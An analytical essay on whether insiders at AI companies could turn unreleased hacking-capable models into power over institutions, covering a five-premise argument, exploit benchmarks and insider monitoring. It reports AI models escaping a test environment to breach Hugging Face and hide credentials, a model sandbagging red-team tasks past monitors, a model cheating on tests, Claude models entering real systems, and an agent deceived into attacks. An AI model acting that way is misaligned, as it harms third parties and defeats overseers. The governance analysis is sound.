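# Unreleased hacking capability inside AI companies as a source of power

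## Zero-days and the argument that insiders could use them for power

AI companies use new models internally before they release them, and some of those models are very good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026), published on 27 October, describes a recent case. Over several months, Anthropic's staff used an unreleased research model to search widely used browsers and operating systems, and produced five working attacks, on Chrome, Safari, Android's lock screen, Windows and Linux. The attacks on Chrome and Safari needed one click from the victim, and the Linux attack needed none. The attacks were carried out in lab tests, and the flaws that Anthropic reported now have fixes, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows*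 (2026). But governments, banks and Anthropic's competitors run this software, and until Anthropic told the software's maker about a flaw, the only people who knew of it, as far as anyone can tell, worked at Anthropic.

Some AI governance researchers worry that an engineer with access to the model, or the chief executive, might use the flaws to break into institutions. Either might also use the flaws to gain leverage over an institution, meaning they could change what it does because they could harm it or withhold protection from it.

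### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what its owner did not permit, such as reading private files or crashing the machine. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announces a programme to fix such flaws, notes that the software behind banks, medical records and power grids has always contained them. Normally the maker learns of a flaw and issues a patch, a corrected version of the software. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the maker does not know about, so it has had zero days to fix the flaw and no patch exists.

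Someone who knows about a vulnerability still needs an exploit to use it. An exploit is working code, or a procedure, that uses the vulnerability to get a result such as control of a machine. Many vulnerabilities never get one. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that processes video for many other programs. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, found the flaw, but the researchers thought it would be hard to turn the flaw into a working exploit.

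Browsers and operating systems also have several layers of defence, and one exploit often gets an attacker through only one of them. Attackers therefore often need an exploit chain, which is several exploits used in sequence, each necessary for the final result. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, from November 2026, reports that the company's cyber model confirmed 948 vulnerabilities in Linux in a single run and wrote patches for them, at a cost of $1.2 million, or about $1,270 each. All 948 let someone who already has limited access to a machine take fuller control of it, so an attacker with no access would need a different exploit first. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) tested Mythos Preview inside Anthropic. They were most concerned by its ability to combine pieces, as it could turn vulnerabilities into partial exploits and then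 assemble those into a complete attack.

Even a complete chain usually gives an attacker only one machine, and a ministry or a bank has thousands. An intrusion campaign takes longer. The attacker has to get into an organisation's network, collect passwords and other credentials, move between machines unnoticed, and reach the target. A zero-day may help with one step, and many campaigns use none. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a case in which AI models carried out such a campaign. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its most capable models had obtained credentials, found a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been running the models in a test environment that it believed was isolated.

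Someone who finds a vulnerability can publish it, sell it, keep it or report it. Security researchers conventionally practice coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the software's maker privately and publishes only after a fix or a deadline. A public flaw usually has a CVE number, which identifies it in a shared catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. A hospital's IT department, for example, can use the number to check whether its machines have the flaw, but it can't look up a zero-day that the finder has kept secret.

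Under Anthropic's coordinated disclosure process, as Carlini and colleagues describe it, the company sorts the flaws its model finds, professional reviewers check the most severe ones by hand, and the company then reports those to the software's maintainers. It promises to publish the details no later than 135 days (90 plus 45) after the report. The report may come well after the model finds the flaw, and a flaw that nobody reports has no publication deadline.

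So a developer ends up with a private store of vulnerabilities and exploits that it (or someone inside it) knows about and the affected software makers do not. This happens even when everyone behaves well, because checking is slow. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities from the previous six months, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. Some of the unreviewed ones will be false alarms.

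The store contains exploits as well as flaws. In April, Carlini and colleagues published cryptographic hashes of a number of vulnerabilities and exploits that they said were "in our possession". A hash is a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from a document, and it reveals nothing useful about the contents. Anthropic published the hashes so that it could later prove to outsiders that it already had the documents in April. The hashes are also a public record that a private company holds working attacks on other people's software.

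### Internal models and missing safeguards

An internal model is one that its developer uses but has not released to the public. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that such a model may be less restricted than public models as well as newer. Developers train public models to refuse harmful requests, but their researchers also work with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request. Companies don't release these models because people would misuse them.

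Developers have good reasons for working this way. They want to know how much damage a model could do if its safeguards failed or a thief copied it, and if the model refuses to write an exploit, they can't tell whether it could have written one. Their own safety rules can also require them to find out. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days*, reported in September that OpenAI's Astra model had reached the "Critical" level of the Preparedness Framework, the company's scheme for rating dangerous capabilities. A model is at that level when it can independently find and exploit zero-days across many well-defended systems. A company probably can't establish this without letting the model try. The models that reached Hugging Face were also running with reduced safeguards for an evaluation.

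Defensive work has the same problem. A request to find a vulnerability in a browser looks much the same whether the person asking wants to fix it or exploit it, so a security team needs a model that will help with both.

The staff who do these jobs therefore work with a model that may be stronger than anything on the market and that does not refuse requests. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) adds that employees who use internal models often have access to sensitive systems, such as the company's security controls and its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Outsiders have little chance to examine a model that only the company uses.

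### Where the worry comes from

The main source is *AI-Enabled Coups*, which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote for the research organisation Forethought in April 2025. Its argument starts from the fact that seizing or keeping power has always required many people, including soldiers to obey orders, officials to administer and workers to turn up. Any of them can refuse, and this protects democracies. If AI systems can do these people's jobs, a small group, or even one person, could seize or keep power without them.

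Forethought describes three ways a few people could use AI to gain power. Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them. They could build secret loyalties into AI systems that other institutions then adopt. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is superhuman at things like weapons development, strategy, persuasion and cyber offence. Hacking falls under this third route, which does not depend on governments or armies first handing their work to AI, although one of the report's scenarios, the hacking of autonomous military systems, does. The imbalance matters because different groups could keep one another in check if everyone had the same capabilities.

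Davidson and his co-authors expect access to become more concentrated in two ways. The number of companies at the frontier may shrink, since training costs keep rising and a company whose AI speeds up its own research could get further ahead of the rest. Within each company, fewer people may have access to the strongest models. Caution adds to this concentration, because the more dangerous a hacking model is, the stronger the case for keeping it from the public, and then from most employees. But such restrictions may not stop a chief executive, who could ask for unmonitored access on the grounds that it saves time or reduces legal liability. Forethought doubts that employees could do much about this.

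Stix and colleagues, writing the same month, started from the secrecy of internal use. They consider two dangers. An AI system could covertly pursue its own goals inside the company, or a person, a group or the company itself could gain power that outsiders neither detect nor constrain. The second danger is the one that concerns insiders.

They argue that these gains could go "undetected" because better software can make AI much more capable without new data centres, which outsiders would notice. They illustrate the speed with a calculation. Suppose AI algorithms normally improve threefold a year, so that the same result takes a third of the computing power, and an internal model speeds up research enough to make that ninefold. After *t* years the gain is 9^*t*, and 9^*t* = 3 when *t* = ½. The company makes a normal year's progress in six months, and the public sees none of it until the next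 release. The ninefold figure is an assumption, chosen to illustrate the scale.

The case for "unconstrained" is that regulators work slowly and a company whose workforce is mostly AI has little to fear from strikes or resignations. Such a company could acquire capabilities that people associate with states, including advanced cyberweapons, without the elections and constitutional limits that states have. In the paper's example, an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted use of the next model and begin, perhaps innocently at first, to use it for personal aims.

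In the spring of 2025, Forethought said explicitly that its risk factors depended on AI much more advanced than what existed then. A year later, on 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model it had used to find thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and browser. The company said it had no plans to make the model generally available, but gave access to partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could fix their software first. Anthropic said AI could now beat all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. That is slightly below the level Forethought had in mind, AI that surpasses the top experts, and it covers only one of the skills on Forethought's list.

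Much of the reaction was about what criminals would do once they had similar models, but Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper on what Anthropic already had. Piper wrote that an underrated feature of the situation was that "a private company now has incredibly powerful zero-day exploits" for almost every well-known software project. Casey Newton, who writes Platformer and whose fiancé works at Anthropic, agreed that this centralised power, and added that it also centralised risk because thieves now had more reason to try to steal Anthropic's model weights.

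The same month, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) listed misuse by lab insiders, citing Davidson and colleagues, among the reasons for making companies report on their internal models. Public debate has mostly focused on other concerns. *Sovereign by necessity?* observes that people increasingly discuss AI hacking in terms of what the machine intends and less in terms of what its human owner intends, whereas the worry about insiders is entirely about the humans.

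### The argument in five premises

Neither Forethought nor Apollo Research sets out the hacking part of the worry as a separate argument. Written out, it needs five premises:

1. **The internal model is well ahead of outsiders' tools.** This difference is the capability lead. It can be a matter of results (what the internal model finds that other tools miss) or of months (how long outsiders take to catch up).
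2. **An insider can use the model for private ends without anyone stopping them.** An insider here is anyone with authorised access to the developer's internal models, from an engineer to the chief executive.
3. **What the model finds stays usable for long enough.** A zero-day loses its value if someone else finds it independently and reports it, and if users then install the patch.
4. **Access to computers can become power over institutions.** The insider has to get from controlling a machine to changing what a government, a bank or a rival company does.
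5. **The law neither deters the insider nor undoes the result.**

If all five premises hold for the same person at the same time, someone inside an AI company could use the company's lead in hacking to gain power over outside institutions. Most replies to the argument address one or two premises. Fast patching addresses the third, but doesn't affect whether anyone inside the company is watching. Giving defenders the model early addresses the first and third, and criminal penalties address the fifth. Because the argument depends on every premise, a reply that fully succeeds against any one of them defeats it.

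Partial success is harder to assess because the premises depend on one another. What counts as "long enough" in the third premise depends on what the insider wants to do under the fourth. Copying a minister's correspondence might take an afternoon, while threatening a bank for a year requires enough exploits to last the year. Leverage that comes from withholding protection requires no break-in, and an executive who decides which companies hear about their flaws first may not have to hide what they are doing from colleagues.

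## How far unreleased models are ahead at hacking, and for how long

The simplest way to measure a capability lead is to give the internal model and the best outside tool the same task and compare how often they succeed. Cost matters too, because a bank's security team might match the internal model's results by spending ten times as much. The third measure is how many months pass before outsiders have an equally good model, since a lead of two weeks is worth much less to an insider than a lead of a year.

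Outsiders can't compare an unreleased model with released ones unless they have access to it. The best evidence comes from Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic let outside evaluators test.

### Success on the same task

The best-known result comes from the browser Firefox. In early 2026 Anthropic worked with its maker, Mozilla, and the public model Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 then succeeded twice in several hundred attempts to turn the flaws into exploits, at a total cost of about $4,000. An exploit counted only if it could read and write a file on the target machine, as a real attacker would want to. A month later Carlini and colleagues reported that the same experiment with Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, plus 29 attempts that gained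 partial control.

The comparison looks fair because both tests used Firefox 147 in the same kind of stripped-down environment, without the browser's sandbox (a layer that confines an attacker who has taken over one part of the program) or its other outer defences. Neither model's exploits would have worked alone against an ordinary user's browser. The number of attempts is less certain. The website AI Productivity reports about 350 for Opus 4.6, a success rate of 0.6%. If Mythos Preview made as many attempts, it succeeded about 52% of the time. Some of its 181 exploits must share a flaw, because Anthropic had sent Mozilla only 112 reports.

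A ratio of ninety to one in finished exploits makes the models look further apart than they are. An exploit usually takes several steps, all of which have to succeed. Suppose there are ten, and a model gets each one right 60% of the time. It completes the exploit in about 0.6% of its attempts (0.6^10). A model that gets each step right 94% of the time completes it in about 54%. So a model that is about one and a half times as reliable at each step can produce ninety times as many exploits. The number of finished exploits is still what matters to an attacker, because completing only nine of the ten steps is no use.

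In Anthropic's other tests, Mythos Preview again has a modest lead over Opus 4.6 at finding flaws and a large one at exploiting them. The company regularly runs its models on about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects, and grades the worst crash each model can cause on a scale of one to five. Opus 4.6 caused around 250 crashes at the two lowest levels, and Mythos Preview caused 595. Mythos Preview also reached level five, which means complete control over what the program does next, on ten fully patched targets. Opus 4.6 didn't reach that level on any target.

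Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company with early access, tried Mythos Preview on more than 50 code repositories, both its own and open-source. It found that other leading models often spotted some of the same bugs but didn't get as far as a practical exploit (Tarre, 2026, *Anthropic model can chain bugs into exploits, Cloudflare*).

Two academic benchmarks appeared over the next few weeks, and Cheng and colleagues give the results for both. ExploitBench, built at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, contains 41 old vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. Mythos Preview got full control of V8 with 21 of them. No other model got full control with any of them under the same conditions, although one did with two when it had proprietary software around it. ExploitGym, led by the University of California, Berkeley, contains 898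 old vulnerabilities and allows two hours for each. With some defences switched off, Mythos Preview exploited 157 and Opus 4.6 exploited 15. Anthropic ran its own models on both benchmarks, though ExploitBench's designers checked the transcripts.

The lead was much smaller in a third test, on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. Mythos Preview stole a simulated $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model.

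The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own evaluation using capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on the expert-level tasks 73% of the time. No model could complete any of those tasks before April 2025.

AISI also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and Opus 4.6, the next best model, completed 16.

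| Test | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox exploits, sandbox removed | 181 | 2 | Carlini and colleagues |
| Complete control, about 7,000 entry points | 10 | 0 | Carlini and colleagues |
| ExploitBench, full control, 41 flaws | 21 | 0 | Cheng and colleagues |
| ExploitGym, 898 flaws | 157 | 15 | Cheng and colleagues |
| The Last Ones, average steps out of 32 | 22 | 16 | AISI |

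The Last Ones is easier to attack than a real network. It has no defenders, and models aren't penalised for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would get into a well-defended organisation. (Hugging Face did have defenders when OpenAI's models reached its production systems in July.) Mythos Preview failed to finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents an industrial control system.

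Anthropic kept improving Claude Mythos after announcing it. By mid-May AISI had tested a newer version, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). A published score can therefore be out of date within weeks, and people inside the company get the better version first.

### Cost per result

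Opus 4.6's two Firefox exploits cost about $2,000 each. Mythos Preview produced an exploit far more useful to an attacker for less than that. Carlini and colleagues gave it a list of known Linux vulnerabilities, and in under a day it combined several of them into an exploit that gives an ordinary user complete control of the machine. But the exploit needs a permission that most well-secured machines don't grant, and the vulnerabilities had been public for over a year.

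The cost of finding a new flaw is harder to estimate. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, in a run that cost less than $50. But nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. Anthropic spent a little under $20,000 on about a thousand runs, which also produced several dozen other findings.

The saving in skilled labour probably matters more than the cost of computing. Carlini and colleagues say Mythos Preview took hours to write exploits that professional testers thought would have taken them weeks. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that the model also turned newly public flaws into working exploits in hours instead of weeks. An insider who once had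 to recruit several specialists, any of whom might refuse or tell others, may no longer need any.

On easier work, however, outsiders often pay less than Anthropic's customers. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares closed models with open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download and run. On individual tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, both solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. One attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, but the two cheaper models didn't get as far.

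An insider's advantage is access to results that outsiders can't yet buy at any price, such as a complete exploit chain against an up-to-date browser. Against a badly defended target, an insider has no obvious cost advantage.

### The exploit chains of October 2026

The evidence about Anthropic's newer, unnamed research model is a list of things it broke, not a score that can be compared with a public model's. The Hacker News describes what each of the five attacks does and requires.

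| Target | Effect | Condition | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Runs code on the computer, outside the browser's sandbox | One visit to a web page, standard Chrome on a Mac | 20 October |
| Safari | Lets a website read data from other sites where the user is signed in | One visit to a malicious page | 29 June |
| Android | Copies photos and other data from a locked phone | Physical access to the phone | Fixed, according to Anthropic |
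| Windows | Crashes a server and keeps it down | Server accepts HTTP/3, a newer web protocol | April |
| Linux | Gives complete control over the network, without a login | Server accepts multipath TCP, which spreads a connection over several routes | 15 October |

The Chrome attack combined four flaws. Anthropic also reported 62 Chrome vulnerabilities to Google, all of critical or high severity, and 13 of them let an attacker escape the sandbox. Google had fixed all 62 by the release of Chrome 156 on 20 October.

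The attacks would give an insider very different abilities. An insider who wanted a minister's email could use the Safari attack from another continent, but would have to steal the minister's phone to use the Android one. The Windows attack exposes no data, but an insider could use it to crash a server repeatedly and disrupt an institution that depends on it.

The Linux attack is the clearest sign of progress since April. Carlini and colleagues had scanned the Linux kernel several thousand times with Mythos Preview and found many flaws that an attacker could trigger over the network, but Linux's layers of defence stopped the model from turning any of them into a working exploit. About six months later, Anthropic had a model that could get through those defences, at least on servers with the setting the attack needs.

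Some of the other work may be less new. Microsoft fixed the Windows flaw in April, the month Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. That same month, Carlini and colleagues published hashes of several exploits, including one that bypassed a phone's lock screen and one that crashed an operating system over the network. These may be the Android and Windows attacks. If they are, the step from Mythos Preview to the research model is smaller than it would appear from the list of five.

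Outsiders can confirm part of Anthropic's account, but not how much of the work the model did. Apple and Google have both credited Anthropic and Claude for specific fixes, though Google's release notes don't do so for all 62 Chrome flaws, and the public record for the Windows flaw doesn't say who found it. Anthropic presents the chains as evidence that the model can create sophisticated multi-step exploits, and says the model needed little human involvement, but The Hacker News points out that the company doesn't break down what people did at each stage.

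People did a significant part of at least some of the April work. Mythos Preview found and combined the first browser flaws without help, and Anthropic's researchers then worked with it to make the attacks more severe. If attacks like these still require a few of the company's best security researchers, most employees couldn't build one alone, and a chief executive would have to persuade those researchers to help.

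On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones and have found them hard to control in internal tests. This supports the idea that unreleased models are well ahead in general ability, but general ability is only a rough guide to how much better they are at hacking.

### Whether developers can measure their own lead

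The evidence comes mainly from developers, who have a motive to exaggerate. *Sovereign by necessity?*, a paper by two academics at the University of Surrey, notes that AI companies need enormous investment and suggests that some of their announcements about dangerous models amount to spreading fear, uncertainty and doubt. But AISI ran its own tests and Google fixed the flaws, so it would be a mistake to dismiss the results on those grounds. There is more reason to doubt the claims that nobody else can check, such as the one about human involvement.

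A developer can also underestimate its model. On 5 November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* that GPT-6 Astra had underperformed on safety research tasks without giving any sign of it. The tasks included red-teaming (attacking a system to test it) and work on exploits. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

After a finding like that, a low score on an exploit test could mean either that the model can't do the task or that it can but held back. OpenAI's own figures might therefore understate its lead. An insider wouldn't necessarily benefit from the hidden capability, because a model that underperforms for the company's testers might also underperform for the insider.

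Scores can also be too high because a model cheats. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, evaluated Zhipu AI's newer model, GLM-5.3. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model succeeded at some multistage attacks but also broke instructions and cheated to get correct answers. ExploitGym addresses a version of this problem by counting an attempt as a success only if the model used the intended flaw. Without that rule, Mythos Preview's total rises from 157 to 226. The strict count is better for comparing models, but it excludes other ways in that a real attacker would use.

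### Months until the public catches up

In May 2026 Cheng and colleagues predicted that models at the level of Mythos Preview would be widely available in 6 to 12 months. Open-weight models are a good test of that prediction because no company can monitor how people use them or withdraw them later.

AISI measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by matching each open-weight model to the closed model with the most similar performance and counting the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as Opus 4.6 from February 2026, and about as well on simulated networks as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro was about five months behind on the short tasks. Overall, AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. It warned that this estimate didn't predict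 how soon open-weight models would match the jump that closed models made in April 2026.

The first sign came in July, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it together, and CAISI (2026) published the results on 23 July. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*. Kimi K3 didn't get full control with any of the 41 vulnerabilities, while the top models did so with 20 on average. On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the top American models.

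Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts, which no model had done before Mythos Preview. Moonshot AI later released the weights, according to TechInformed. So about three months after Anthropic's announcement, the public was getting a model that could sometimes take over a small, weakly defended network once someone had given it access, but still couldn't complete a serious browser exploit.

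GLM-5.3 closed most of the remaining gap within weeks. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote for Anthropic on 29 September that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete exploits without human help (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). In Anthropic's test, GLM-5.3 produced exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Blanco, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

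Anthropic isn't a neutral judge, because it competes with Zhipu AI and has argued that its own cautious release was right. But CAISI had separately assessed GLM-5.3 on 17 September and found it the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. Zhipu AI had released the weights by early September, about five months after Mythos Preview was announced. The release came less than four months after Cheng and colleagues made their forecast, well under their lower estimate of six months.

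Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, replied to Anthropic's warning on 6 October. According to Blanco, he pointed out that more than a month after the release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. This is weak evidence, since attackers rarely announce which model they used, and a month is a short time for them to plan an intrusion and for anyone to discover it. But it does count against the idea that a model like this is enough to cause immediate chaos.

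An insider's lead lasts longer than five months because it includes the time staff use a model before it is announced. Anthropic's researchers had spent about a month testing Mythos Preview by 7 April, which brings their lead to at least six months. The October research model had been in use for several months when Anthropic described it, and it was still unreleased.

A company can also renew its lead by building a better model before others catch up. By the time GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up with Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff were already working with the research model. Someone planning to misuse a company's models over a year or two wouldn't need any single model to stay ahead throughout, provided the company kept making better ones.

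The lag can shorten without the lead shrinking if AI is also improving faster. AISI tracks the length of the cyber tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert. If that length doubles every *D* months and outsiders are *L* months behind, the insider's model can handle tasks 2^(*L*/*D*) times as long as the outsiders' models can. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026.

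At the middle of AISI's range for the lag in each period, the insider's model could handle tasks twice as long as the outsiders' could in 2025 (*L* = 8, *D* = 8) and about 2.25 times as long in 2026 (*L* = 5.5, *D* = 4.7). Outsiders were catching up almost a third sooner in 2026, but each month of delay left them further behind than before, so the lead in ability hardly changed. These figures are rough, and AISI doesn't yet know whether the even faster progress of April 2026 was a new trend or a single jump.

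### Rival developers and intelligence agencies

The lead over other large developers is much shorter. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared in the same month as Mythos Preview. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on AISI's hardest capture-the-flag tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts. CAISI wrote that by July four publicly released closed models had finished The Last Ones, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. Both beat Mythos Preview's first result from three and a half months earlier.

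The public record doesn't show either Anthropic or OpenAI leading the other at hacking by even six months. This weakens one version of the worry, in which a single company has hacking abilities that nobody else can match. But companies don't publish results for every internal model, so a rival could be further ahead or behind than its public releases suggest.

Two AI companies having equally capable models does little for a hospital or a ministry that uses neither company's strongest model. Even a customer with access to the same model may get less from it than an insider, because the public version has safeguards enabled. AISI and CAISI tested the American models with safeguards disabled, to see the most they could do. An employee with an unrestricted copy could therefore keep an advantage over paying customers after the model's release, even though the lead in months would nominally be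 zero.

Intelligence agencies are the hardest group to compare with AI companies, because they don't publish benchmark results. Large agencies don't need an AI model to obtain zero-days, since they can employ specialists or buy exploits. They can also use commercial models. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes how a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state deceived the company's coding agent into attacking about thirty organisations in 2025, with the AI doing an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. An insider at an AI company might find more flaws in a month than such an agency could, but probably couldn't count on having an ability the agency lacks.

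Smaller states can lose access to the best models altogether. In June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to get a licence before giving its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. A government that then has to fall back on open-weight models is about five months behind the models Anthropic has announced, and further behind those Anthropic's staff are using.

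## Which insiders could use such a model, and who would notice

Besides a strong model, an employee who wanted to break into a ministry would need computing time to search for flaws, a network connection that could reach the ministry, and colleagues who either don't notice or don't say anything.

Computing time is probably the easiest of these to get. Finding the OpenBSD flaw took about a thousand runs, and a company that makes more than a hundred thousand test runs might not notice another thousand.

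Hacking with such a model leaves traces. Developers keep transcripts of what people ask a model to do and what it does in response, and the target has its own logs, which nobody at the AI company controls. How much these traces matter depends on the insider, because some insiders can explain them away and others can decide who reads them.

| Position | Already has | Still needs | Where traces remain | Who could stop them |
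|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive or founder | Authority over access, budgets and staff | Technical help or unmonitored access, and silence from those who know | Requests for access, staff's memories, the target's logs | The board, staff who refuse or report it |
| Researcher on the security-testing team | An unrestricted model, a testing budget, a reason to run attacks | A connection to the target, inattentive teammates | Model transcripts, network logs, the target's logs | Teammates, the company's security staff |
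| Administrator who controls logs | A view of everyone's activity, perhaps the power to change the record | Use of the model and computing time | Copies of logs held elsewhere, spending records, the target's logs | Other administrators, outside investigators |
| Outsider with stolen access | The model, at someone else's expense | Access that lasts | Usage records at the developer or its contractor, the target's logs | The developer, once it notices |

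An outsider who gains access without authorisation may end up with the same model as an insider, and the company has to notice them in much the same way.

### Researchers who attack software for a living

A researcher on the security-testing team could misuse such a model with the least risk of being noticed, because their job is to make models attack things. Transcripts that would be alarming if they came from the marketing department are routine for that team.

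The break-in at Hugging Face gives some idea of how closely anyone was watching this kind of work in the summer of 2026. Nobody at OpenAI intended an attack. The company was testing models on ExploitGym, and the models broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. But OpenAI's security staff still had to see the activity, work out that it was not a normal test, and stop it, much as they would have if a colleague had been responsible.

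OpenAI's staff saw warning signs two weeks before the company's models broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity on the research network on 27 June. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the people on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. After another alert on 5 July, responders found that the models had taken over an internal service. OpenAI shut that service down and let cyber tests resume on 7 July. Between 11 and 13 July the models broke into Hugging Face's production systems, where they ran code on 41 server workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

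Hugging Face was the first to notice the break-in itself. Its monitoring system, which uses a language model to pick out real warnings from routine alerts, flagged the intrusion. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, after it had closed the flaws, removed the intruder and told law enforcement. The security company Elastic puts the total at about 17,600 reconstructed actions from 9 to 13 July, or roughly 150 an hour. A human intruder would probably have worked more slowly and drawn less attention.

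Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it, or with which model. When its investigators asked commercial models to analyse the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests, so the investigators used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead. An insider with an unrestricted model wouldn't have faced this obstacle.

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Two days later OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert. On 20 July its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the models had stored outside the company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in, and that its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* points out that OpenAI announced its responsibility the next day,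 five days after Hugging Face had published its account.

In that announcement, OpenAI (2026) said its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. This fairly describes what happened on OpenAI's own network, but the victim had already caught the intruder. OpenAI took 23 days from the first alert to realise that its models had attacked another company, and it concedes in its technical report that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

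The decision on 27 June is the most worrying part for the argument about insiders. The alarm worked and people investigated, but they let the run continue because it was part of a test. A researcher who labelled a private attack as an evaluation might have been allowed to continue too.

Insiders would have less chance of going unnoticed now. Since the incident, OpenAI has tightened network access for research, centralised its incident response and begun to monitor the written reasoning that models produce as they work. It also ran the automatic review system from its public products over records of the incident, and found that the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI already had this system but did not use it in these tests. Testers often have good reasons to work without such tools, so a company that wants to guard against its own researchers has to control who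 can switch them off.

### Break-ins the targets missed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. The earliest was in April.

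Four of the six runs hit the same organisation, where the model took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In another run, a model got into the systems of a security company. In the remaining run, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one of them. The models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, rather than sophisticated zero-days. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before it published, and neither had noticed anything.

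Anthropic began the review on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The evidence had been in the transcripts for up to three months. Anthropic told the organisations on 27 July. It acknowledges that monitoring the tests as they ran could have revealed the problem sooner. Its testing partner, Irregular, told Axios that it was still carrying out its own investigation (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*).

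The three models involved behaved differently when they saw signs that a target was real. Claude Opus 4.7 continued. Claude Mythos 5 considered that the target might be real but convinced itself otherwise. The newest, an internal research model, concluded that the target was real and stopped.

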